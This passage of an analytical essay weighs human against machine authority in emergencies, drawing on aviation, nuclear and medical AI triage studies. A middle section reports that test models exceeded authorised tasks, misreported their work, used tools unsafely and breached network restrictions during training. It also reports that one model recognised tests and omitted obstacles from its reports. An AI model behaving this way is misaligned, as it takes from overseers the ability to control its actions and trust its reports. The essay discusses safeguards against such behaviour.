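Petrov's case supports the argument from novelty well. The satellite system's designers had not allowed for that pattern of sunlight, and Petrov corrected the error with knowledge about how wars start, which the system did not use. A machine could apply the same reasoning, but only if someone had thought to include it.

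The case also depends heavily on who was on duty. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that another officer would probably have raised the alarm. If he was right, a policy of leaving the decision to a person would have failed on most other nights. No one knows whether a different report would have led to war, because Petrov could not launch missiles and his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation.

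Waiting was useful to Petrov because it brought new information. Real missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and ground radar would have picked them up on the way. He could doubt the first signal because a second, independent one was due before time ran out.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, roughly two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls and, within about a minute, told the air traffic controller that he could not get back to LaGuardia and might end up in the Hudson River. He landed on the river about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

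The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 accident report contains much evidence for leaving such decisions to a person. The manufacturer had written the checklist for losing both engines for failures at cruising altitude, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, almost at once instead of waiting to reach that step in the checklist. This kept the aircraft's electrical and flight control systems fully working. He also explained that turning back would have been irrevocable, because an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to go.

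Investigators then had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. When the pilots turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. They did best with LaGuardia's runway 13, which they reached in 5 of 7 attempts. The investigators considered an immediate turn unrealistic, since a real crew needs time to recognise what has happened and decide what to do. In the one run with a 35-second delay before the turn, the pilot failed to reach runway 13.

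A rough calculation shows why 35 seconds matter so much. At 200 knots, an aircraft covers about 3.6 kilometres in that time. If it is flying away from the runway, it has to glide the same distance back. Assuming it loses one metre of height for every 17 it travels, it loses about 420 metres flying out and back, nearly half the height at which the birds struck. The real aircraft was already turning for part of that time, so it would have lost less.

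Supporters of autonomous machines can point to those 35 seconds, which people need to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. A machine that did both in 2 seconds might have landed the aircraft on a runway. The simulator runs suggest that this was physically possible, but they do not show how long the aircraft could have delayed turning back and still reached a runway, because the investigators report only one run with any delay.

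Even turning back instantly would have been a gamble. If every failed attempt killed everyone on board, a success rate of 5 in 7 would mean an average of 44 deaths, plus anyone killed on the ground in one of the most crowded cities in the United States. The river was the better choice if the expected number of deaths there was lower. Nobody could have known that number beforehand, but the Safety Board concluded that ditching offered the best chance of survival. A fast machine that estimated its chances poorly might have turned back and crashed.

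Flight computers also helped with the river landing. Sullenberger chose where to land, but the Airbus's computers limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, so he could pull the control stick all the way back just before touchdown without stalling the aircraft.

Waiting helped Petrov, because each minute brought him closer to a radar reading that could confirm or refute the alarm, but it hurt Sullenberger, who was losing height every second and could reach fewer runways as he did. A person's ability to pause and doubt is most useful when better information will arrive before the options run out.

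### Famous rescues are a selected sample

Petrov and Sullenberger are famous because they turned out to be right. Suppose people overrule or depart from automatic systems on 100 occasions, preventing a disaster on 30 and causing one on 70. If journalists credit human judgement for 20 of the rescues, but describe only 5 of the disasters as cases of someone overruling a machine, the public will hear of 25 cases. People will appear to have been right 80% of the time, when they were actually right 30% of the time.

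The problem also affects Klein's evidence. He interviewed commanders who had survived long careers, and he relied on their memories of how they had made decisions. He could not interview firefighters who had died because their intuition was wrong. Selection can also make people look worse than they are, because investigators study an explosion like the one in Texas far more closely than the many building fires where the same routine worked.

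Petrov's decision is evidence that a person can catch an error that a system's designers did not foresee. To learn how often this happens, researchers would need a record of every occasion on which someone rejected a machine's output, including the occasions that ended badly. The argument from responsibility does not require such a record, because it does not depend on how often people are right.

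### When a person can only approve

Holding a person responsible is hard to defend if their role has shrunk to pressing a button. In the reactor example, advisory mode met the 180-second limit only if the operator accepted the machine's diagnosis without checking it. An operator who does that gives permission without exercising judgment. If the recommendation is wrong, it seems unfair to hold the operator responsible for an error they had no time to find.

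SAPEA accepts much of this objection. It cites research on meaningful human control and says that requiring approval preserves human authority only if the person can understand and question the advice. It recommends identifying the points at which people must decide, defining in advance when they should override the machine, logging decisions and rehearsing escalation procedures for a crisis. A person also needs a workable alternative, because someone who can only accept the machine's plan or do nothing has little choice.

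The response to the 2015 earthquake in Nepal came closer to these conditions. Rescue Global, a disaster relief charity, used a system from a British research project called ORCHID, which combined satellite images, social media posts and reports from the public. According to SAPEA, when responders were short of time, they had the system draft plans, then tested and changed the drafts themselves. The system kept checking whether each plan's assumptions still held. The review credits the deployment with helping to save lives, but doesn't estimate how many or compare the response with one that didn't use the system. Nick Jennings, who helped develop the idea behind ORCHID, was also a member of the group that wrote the review.

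Rescue Global's staff could rework a plan because they had time to try several versions, but the reactor operator had 15 seconds. If an emergency leaves no time to understand and question a recommendation, a person can take real responsibility only beforehand, by deciding whether to install the machine, what it may do and when it must stop.

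## The case for dividing authority in advance

Supporters of dividing authority in advance hold that one emergency involves many separate jobs, and that whether a machine or a person should respond depends on the job. A machine that can safely be allowed to open a cooling valve by itself perhaps should not be allowed to release gas over a town by itself. A company or regulator would decide on the jobs one at a time, with months to argue about each, and would be accountable for the result, as ministers could be for a rule about the dam's gates.

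The two sides agree on much of this. People who favour machines point to narrow functions that engineers could test, and people who favour human decisions make an exception for Auto GCAS, but neither side offers a rule for the many cases in between.

### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

The best-known scheme for dividing the work comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers can give each function a different degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the reactor with the failed cooling pump and the river town with one road, the result might look like this:

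| Function | Reactor (180 seconds) | River town (six hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Machine reads every sensor | Machine reads the gauges, officer telephones villages |
| Analyse it | Machine diagnoses the fault | Machine forecasts the flood, officer checks the forecast |
| Decide | Machine, without approval | Officer |
| Act | Machine opens the valve | Police and drivers move residents |

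Advisory, veto and autonomous modes describe only how a system's decisions are made, so calling a whole system "autonomous" leaves out how it gets its information and who carries out its decisions.

Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They want designers to look first at how it affects the workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills of the people who remain, and then at its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

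The functions are hard to separate in practice. An officer who sees only the three gauges that a machine has ranked as urgent still makes the decision, but the machine has already narrowed it. Assigning the decision to a person gives that person little control unless they can also get information the machine did not select.

### When acting is worth the risk

Whoever decides has to act on uncertain signs. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. Acting prevents a loss if it is real and causes one if it is not, so on average acting is worthwhile when:

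p × (loss avoided) > (1 − p) × (loss from a false alarm)

Solving for p gives the threshold above which a responder should act:

p > loss from a false alarm / (loss avoided + loss from a false alarm)

The first example is a reversible action, with invented numbers. A security program detects signs that an attacker may have taken over an office computer. A real attack would spread and do £200,000 of damage unless the program disconnected the computer from the network. Disconnecting it costs £200 in lost work whether or not the attack is real. This saves £199,800 if the attack is real and loses £200 if it is a false alarm, so the program should disconnect the computer if the chance of an attack is above a threshold of 200 / (200 + 199,800), or 0.1%.

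Suppose that flooding the chemical reactor has failed, and the only remaining way to stop the vessel from bursting is to vent poisonous gas into the air, where it can't be recovered. Suppose also that a burst would do £100 million of harm, counting deaths and injuries, and the gas would do £40 million. Venting in a real emergency would then avoid a net loss of £60 million, while venting on a false alarm would cause a loss of £40 million. The threshold is 40 / 100, or 40%, which is 400 times as high as for the computer.

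The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the neighbours have left and the gas would now do only £5 million of harm, the threshold drops to 5%. Staff at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant faced a similar choice in March 2011, when pressure was rising in the containment around one reactor. According to a 2011 timeline by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, they waited for confirmation that a nearby town had evacuated before setting out to open the vent valves.

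The inequality compares acting now with never acting, and so leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the chance of a burst is 50%, and a second pressure sensor will settle the matter in two minutes:

- Venting now costs £40 million, whether or not the danger is real.
- Never venting costs £50 million on average.
- Waiting, and then venting only if the danger is real, costs £20 million on average.

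At 50%, venting is the better choice under the threshold, but waiting halves the loss if there is time. If the vessel would burst within one minute, the operator can compare only the first two figures and should vent. There is little reason to wait with the office computer, because the program can isolate it now, investigate, and reconnect it an hour later.

### Who should act

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Sheridan and Parasuraman, gives a test for whether a person or a machine should act. The test compares how often each misses a real failure and how often each reacts to a false one, then weighs those errors by their cost and by how common real failures are. The table below applies the idea to 1,000 suspicious events, of which 10 are real failures. The error rates are invented, and the costs are those of the computer and the vent.

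| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies missed | 5% | 40% |
| False alarms acted on | 2% | 0.1% |
| Avoidable loss, isolating computers | £104,000 | £799,000 |
| Avoidable loss, venting gas | £822 million | £280 million |

The same machine is a better responder than the same person when the action is isolating computers, but a worse one when it is venting gas. The machine is quick to act, which works well when a mistaken action does little harm but is disastrous when it does great harm. A company could not work this out from knowing only which of them is more accurate overall. It would need error rates for both, and nobody has good ones for rare emergencies.

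An allocation rule can therefore use four quantities. The cost of a wrong action and the cost of no action set the threshold for acting. The time budget and whether anyone can undo the action then do most of the work of choosing the responder:

| | Action can be undone | Action cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| People have time to understand | Machine acts and reports, or a person can veto | Machine advises, person decides |
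| People have no time | Machine acts and reports | Machine acts only on a trigger that people have specified and tested in advance |

Flooding the reactor belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. It ruins the batch permanently, but losing a batch does far less harm than an explosion, and an operator would act too late. Venting belongs there too if the vessel is about to burst, but its threshold is much higher, so it requires much stronger evidence, such as agreement between several sensors. If engineers cannot specify a trigger they trust, they can try to change the plant so that the decision no longer falls in that corner, for instance by fitting a tank to catch the gas or a larger vessel that gives the operator ten more minutes.

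*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes dividing authority by risk alone. AI may decide low-risk matters by itself, may propose decisions under supervision when the risk is moderate, and may only support a human decision when the risk is high. This rule works well for the river town. At the reactor, it would lead to an explosion, because the high risk means a human must decide, and the operator needs 230 seconds but has only 180.

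Computer security comes closer to the four-part rule. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, recommends that automated defences start with tightly limited actions, be allowed wider ones as people gain confidence in them, and be able to reverse their actions quickly. The limits need to cover the number of actions as well as the kind. Isolating one computer costs £200 in the example, but isolating all 5,000 computers in a hospital would cost far more than 5,000 times that, because staff would have no working computers left. A sensible rule might let the machine isolate ten computers an hour and require a person's approval for any more.

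### Automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors

Nuclear power shows that such a division can last for decades. In a common design, the pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Separate sensor channels monitor quantities such as pressure, temperature and power. If the readings on enough channels, typically two out of four, pass a fixed limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods then drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure also releases the rods, so the system defaults to the safer action.

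The voting reduces needless shutdowns. If each of four channels had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false signal in a given month, a system that reacted to any one of them would shut the reactor down needlessly in about 4 months out of 1,000. Requiring two signals at once reduces that to about 6 months in a million, provided the channels fail independently. The system also still works if one channel is dead.

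Nuclear regulators have also set out when safety systems should act without operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements call for automatic safety actions wherever a fault needs a prompt response. They allow designers to rely on operators only if there is enough time between detecting the fault and having to act. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically and work without human help when a fault develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes.

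The 30-minute period limits what designers may count on, but operators may still intervene sooner. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, early intervention made an accident much worse. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, and emergency pumps began feeding water into the cooling system about two minutes later. Coolant was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, but one instrument indicated that the system held too much water. Within minutes the operators cut the flow from the pumps, and about half of the core eventually melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

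The plant's designers had decided in advance that a machine would start the pumps, but they left people to judge when to stop them from instruments that could be misleading. A division of authority is incomplete unless it specifies who may cancel an automatic action and on what evidence.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision is close, the two aircraft's systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres and give their crews spoken commands.

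The one controller working in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb and the freighter's issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the freighter's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

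Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules and the manuals of operators and manufacturers were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an addition. The controller could not see TCAS commands on his screen, so he repeated his instruction to descend without knowing that it contradicted one. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

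In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, clarified that a crew receiving a TCAS command must follow it at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over, but otherwise keeps authority during the flight.

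TCAS is the better choice for those last seconds because it coordinates both aircraft directly, while a controller has to speak to each crew in turn. But much of the benefit comes from having any clear order of precedence. If both crews had obeyed the controller, the freighter would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other. They would also have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Instead, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Each response was reasonable, but together they caused a collision that killed everyone on both aircraft.

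TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, shows why separating the functions is useful. It gathers and analyses the information and chooses the manoeuvre, but on most airliners a pilot still flies it. Warnings from different machines also need an order of priority. A crew that hears a ground warning and a TCAS command together has to respond to the ground warning first.

### Whether a machine stays within its authority

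A division of authority works only if each party keeps to its share. TCAS cannot reroute a flight and a reactor's protection system cannot start a pump in another plant, because neither has the means. A general agent can have many tools, and an instruction may be all that keeps it to its share.

OpenAI ran into this problem in September 2026, when it abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when doing so was unsafe.

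Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within permitted limits. Emergencies make that balance harder. A responder should not give up because the first valve is stuck, but an agent that has learned to persist can treat a missing permission as just another obstacle.

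Reports from the same month also show that people may be slow to react when an agent breaks its restrictions. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Both delays were longer than the three minutes available at the reactor.

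Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

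How far the new model solves the problem is unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which states that the model performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as people intend. That is only as reassuring as GPT-6 Astra's own record, which is mixed:

- In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its Sol model.
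- Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers, though only in simulations.

A model can evidently keep to its limits better in routine office work and worse when it has a demanding goal and powerful tools. An emergency is more like the second situation. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes it harder to infer from any test how it would behave in a real emergency.

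According to the documentation that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when it describes its work. In autonomous mode, people depend on the machine's report to find out what it did. If an agent isolates ten computers and does not mention that it failed to isolate an eleventh, the people reviewing its work will think the attack is over. So they need network records that the agent cannot edit.

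Supporters of dividing authority can reply that nobody should rely on an agent's good behaviour. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe *bounded deployment*, in which operators restrict what a system can do by limiting its permissions, routing its access to tools through an intermediary, and requiring human approval at certain points. They also keep a way to reverse its actions. Under this arrangement, the agent at the chemical plant would have no working connection to the vent. OpenAI's decision to train without internet access follows the same logic.

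The reply is strong, with two qualifications. First, the model that reached the chatbot was under a technical restriction, and it found the gap. Second, tight restrictions remove some of a general agent's appeal, because an agent limited to five approved tools is little help in an emergency that requires a sixth.

### Recognising which rule applies

During a real emergency, someone has to work out which row and column of the table it belongs to. Instructions for general agents already depend on the machine being able to do this. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to carry on where its assumptions are reasonable and reversible, and to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive, which requires the model to recognise such actions.

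Even a small error rate in sorting computers can make the threshold for isolating them far too low. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the computers listed as ordinary office machines actually controls equipment in an operating theatre, and that cutting it off would do £1 million of harm. The average cost of isolating a computer on the list rises from £200 to about £10,200. The threshold for acting rises from 0.1% to about 5%, so a program that still isolates computers at 0.1% will do more harm than good. Computer Weekly says that automated defences must know what each device does and what depends on it, and adds that many organisations do not know this themselves.

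One remedy is to tie authority to signs that a responder can measure before diagnosing the cause. A TCAS command is such a sign, since a crew can follow it without knowing why the other aircraft is there. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators respond to readings such as falling pressure or rising temperature before they have identified the accident. This saves diagnosis time but, like the preventive actions in a plant fire, it leads to some unnecessary actions. It also works only for dangers that somebody has linked to a reading.

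For everything else, either a person sorts the emergencies, which uses some of the time available, or the machine does. A machine that sorts emergencies partly sets its own authority, because if it wrongly classes an event as urgent and reversible, it is then allowed to act on that mistake. Designers can require it to call a person whenever the classification is uncertain. That suits the river town, where an unnecessary call takes a few minutes. At the reactor, a call could use up the 180 seconds, so the engineers would have to decide beforehand whether the machine should flood the vessel when the classification is uncertain.

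## Whether the machine is better informed

A machine that classifies emergencies, or advises a person who does, is useful only if it is well informed. Supporters of autonomous machines claim that it would be better informed than the people at the scene, but that can mean four different things:

- *General knowledge*: the responder knows the facts that matter in this kind of emergency. In the tanker example, one such fact is that the liquid gives off poisonous gas when it meets water.
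- *Retrieval*: the responder finds the relevant fact in time, even if the crew reports only "a clear liquid".
- *Case data*: the responder has the facts of this particular emergency, such as the hazard number on the lorry, the direction of the wind and whether children are in the playground.
- *Judgement*: the responder draws the right conclusion, for instance to use dry sand and clear the playground first.

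A responder usually needs all four, so the chances multiply:

chance of a correct response = knows × retrieves × has the data × judges correctly

Each factor is the chance of success given success in the ones before it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Machine far away | Crew at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the relevant fact | 99% | 70% |
| Retrieves it | 95% | 80% |
| Has the data on this case | 60% | 95% |
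| Judges correctly | 80% | 90% |
| All four | 45% | 48% |

The machine has far more information about chemicals than the crew but does slightly worse, because the crew can see the lorry. Adding every remaining fact about chemicals would raise its result by less than one percentage point. Giving it the data in 90% of cases instead of 60%, perhaps through a camera on the fire engine, would raise the result from 45% to 68%.

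Language models can do well on medical licensing exams, so their general knowledge of medicine is no longer much in doubt. Establishing how well they use that knowledge on real cases is harder, and some of the most careful tests come from emergency medicine.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians on 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The comparison had four steps:

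1. The researchers took the text in each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed how urgent the case was (triage), when an emergency physician examined the patient, and when the hospital admitted the patient to a ward or intensive care.
2. They gave the same text to o1, to another OpenAI model called GPT-4o and to two senior internists, who are specialists in adult medicine. Each produced a list of up to five possible diagnoses.
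3. Software put all the lists into the same format, to hide whether a person or a machine had written them.
4. Two other senior internists scored each list from 0 to 5 against the patient's final diagnosis. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports that the records at triage held little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint and first vital signs, with a note and a provisional diagnosis from the nurse. By admission, they also held laboratory results, scan reports and the assessments of several doctors.

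The share of patients for whom each list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis was:

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The researchers found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. The disguise worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

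At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. Its lead was just as wide at the emergency physician's examination, at 8 and 15 patients, although Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage. The lead narrowed only at admission, to 2 and 9, when the record also held the admitting doctors' findings.

A likely explanation is that general knowledge and retrieval matter most when little else is known about the patient. Someone who reads "chest pain, 58, fast pulse" has to think of the illnesses that fit, and a language model can draw on knowledge of a great many. Once a scan has shown a blood clot in the lung, most physicians will diagnose it correctly. If that explanation is right, the machine's advantage is largest early in an emergency, when the most time remains to use it.

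### What the Boston result leaves open

Everyone read the same text, so neither side had more information about the case. That makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the advantage a doctor normally has from meeting the patient. The physicians' 50% to 55% at triage therefore measures how well two internists diagnose from a nurse's notes, and emergency physicians at the bedside might do better.

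The measure also counts a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in it. On 143 published teaching cases, a preview version of o1 listed the correct diagnosis 78% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time. The ranking matters because a machine in autonomous mode may have to act on a single diagnosis, while a doctor can investigate several. The most dangerous possibility also matters more than the most probable one. In another set of teaching cases, the preview model named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than physicians did.

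The sample has only 76 patients, so each percentage in the table could easily be ten points too high or too low. According to the preprint, it includes only patients whom the hospital later admitted. Nobody in it came in with a harmless complaint and went home, so the result doesn't measure specificity. The two graders were also on the research team and had set the final diagnoses themselves, although they used the full record, including later visits.

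Diagnosis is only part of emergency care. Staff often also have to decide whom to treat first, whom to admit and what to do immediately. Peter Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model could name the right illness and still recommend unnecessary tests that harm the patient. In the study, o1 did not change any patient's treatment, so the researchers could not measure its effect on health. They call for trials that would measure it.

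Some of these limits may make the machine look better than it is, but the model's age probably makes it look worse. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it several times. The researchers expect newer models to do at least as well.

The paper's other experiments used written cases, and some show much larger gaps. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the preview model scored a median of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. A critical letter by allenlimd, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this gap does not clearly show that the model is superior, but calls the emergency department experiment well engineered. The Boston patients are also better evidence because nobody had edited their records into exam questions. The researchers warn that tidy cases may overstate how well a model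 handles messy ones.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health, including how urgently to see a clinician. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published a test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

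Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each case, using clinical guidelines. In half of the cases only one level was acceptable, and ChatGPT Health did best with the moderately urgent ones:

| Correct advice | Share of responses that gave it |
|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% |

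The tool *under-triaged* the other 52% of emergencies, meaning it rated them as less urgent than they were. It told those patients to see a doctor within a day or two.

The 52% figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, all from two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in none of its 128 responses. The results show that the tool can fail badly on emergencies that look moderate now but are getting worse. The 52% should not be read as an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

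The tool's explanations suggest that its general knowledge and retrieval were adequate but its judgement failed. It also had the case data, which the researchers had put in the message. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetic case, it correctly named the condition but sometimes still advised against going straight to hospital.

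Adding measurements raised accuracy across all the clear cases from 55% to 78%, largely because the tool stopped sending people with minor complaints to a doctor when a test result was normal. The extra data did not reliably help in emergencies, where under-triage went from 47% to 56%, a difference small enough to be chance. In the diabetic case, however, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times when given symptoms alone, but failed to do so 5 times out of 16 when also given blood results that the physicians still considered an emergency.

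Irrelevant data could also change the response. In one scenario, a patient reported suicidal thoughts. The tool displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 responses when the scenario included no test results, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results.

A companion's remark playing down the symptoms made a difference only in borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable. In those cases, the advice shifted in 13% of responses with such a remark and 3% without one. The paper's summary gives an odds ratio of 11.7, but the share of responses that shifted rose about fourfold, not twelvefold. Of the 32 responses that shifted after such a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range.

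It is also unclear whether a responder should ignore the companion. A wife who says that her husband's breathing always sounds like that may be giving useful information, or she may be wrong, and he may die as a result. A good nurse would ask her a few questions before giving the remark any weight, but the test did not allow questions.

### Repeat tests with other models

OpenAI does not appear to have published a detailed reply, but other researchers have challenged the method. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, to use only the information in the message and to ask nothing. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that people do not use health chatbots like this. They gave the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in several formats.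 On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged:

- 17% of responses with the original prompt;
- 50% when the message read like a patient's and the model answered in its own words;
- 21% when the message read like a patient's but the model had to choose a letter.

Removing the artificial format made the measured result much worse. But every free-text answer counted as an error had told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and two AI models had to judge which of the four levels that advice matched. Of all the free-text answers, 60% also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient could check or report. Someone with asthma may reach hospital in time by following such advice, but may be too breathless to read it.

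In another experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case of their own and got the reverse pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The question format can therefore affect whether a model appears to pass or fail.

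This criticism weakens the 52% as a measure of what patients would experience, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health would do better, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to it in Australia. Their work also raises doubts about the answer key. They asked a physician to review 15 of the answers that were hardest to score, and the physician's recommendation fell within the official range for only 6 of them. If physicians disagree that much about difficult cases, some of a machine's "errors" are differences of opinion.

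Other tests suggest that the problem has shrunk in some newer models but hasn't disappeared. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gives little reason to rely on machines to ask for human help when they are likely to be wrong. The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and stated high confidence in all 23, so calling in a person whenever a chatbot reported doubt would have caught none of these errors. The chatbots stated high confidence in 96% of all their ratings.

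### Naming the illness and judging the urgency

The Boston result and the ChatGPT Health result seem to conflict, but they measure different things.

| | Boston patients | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the illness? | How soon does the patient need care? |
| Answer | Up to five diagnoses | One of four levels |
| Cases | 76 patients whom the hospital admitted | 60 written cases, from trivial to urgent |
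| Who described the patient | Nurses and doctors | Researchers, in the patient's voice |
| Compared with | Two physicians | An answer key |

A responder can identify the right diagnosis and still give the wrong advice. In the Boston test, a model that listed "diabetic ketoacidosis" would have scored full marks even if it would have told the patient to wait until tomorrow. ChatGPT Health made almost exactly this mistake. A needless trip to hospital usually does much less harm than a missed emergency, yet when seeing a doctor within 48 hours and going to the emergency department were both acceptable, the tool recommended the slower option 73% of the time.

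The systems differed as well. OpenAI built o1 as a general model and ChatGPT Health as a consumer product, and neither result shows how the other system would have done.

The 52% also doesn't show that the machine is worse than a person. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in these cases, but they did not give the 60 cases to a separate group of doctors or nurses. Without the machine, the patient and their family often judge the urgency themselves, and they may also decide to wait until morning. To show who is better informed, a study would have to put both questions to the machine and to the people it might replace.

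### Disaster decisions

In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) claim that their system was 38.93% more accurate than human operators. The system was right 88% of the time and the operators 63.34%. The difference is about 25 percentage points, which is 38.93% of the operators' score.

The "human operators" were 61 people with some experience of a disaster: 30 volunteers, 19 victims and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief. The researchers found them through Facebook, LinkedIn and personal contacts, partly by searching for posts about floods in Kerala and a typhoon and an earthquake in Taiwan. The researchers do not report that any of the 61 had trained for the tasks in the test, and the stakeholders scored about the same as the victims.

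Each scenario consisted of five questions:

1. Is this social media post, with its picture, informative about the disaster?
2. What kind of humanitarian need or activity does it concern?
3. How severe is the damage in this post?
4. Does this satellite image show major damage or none?
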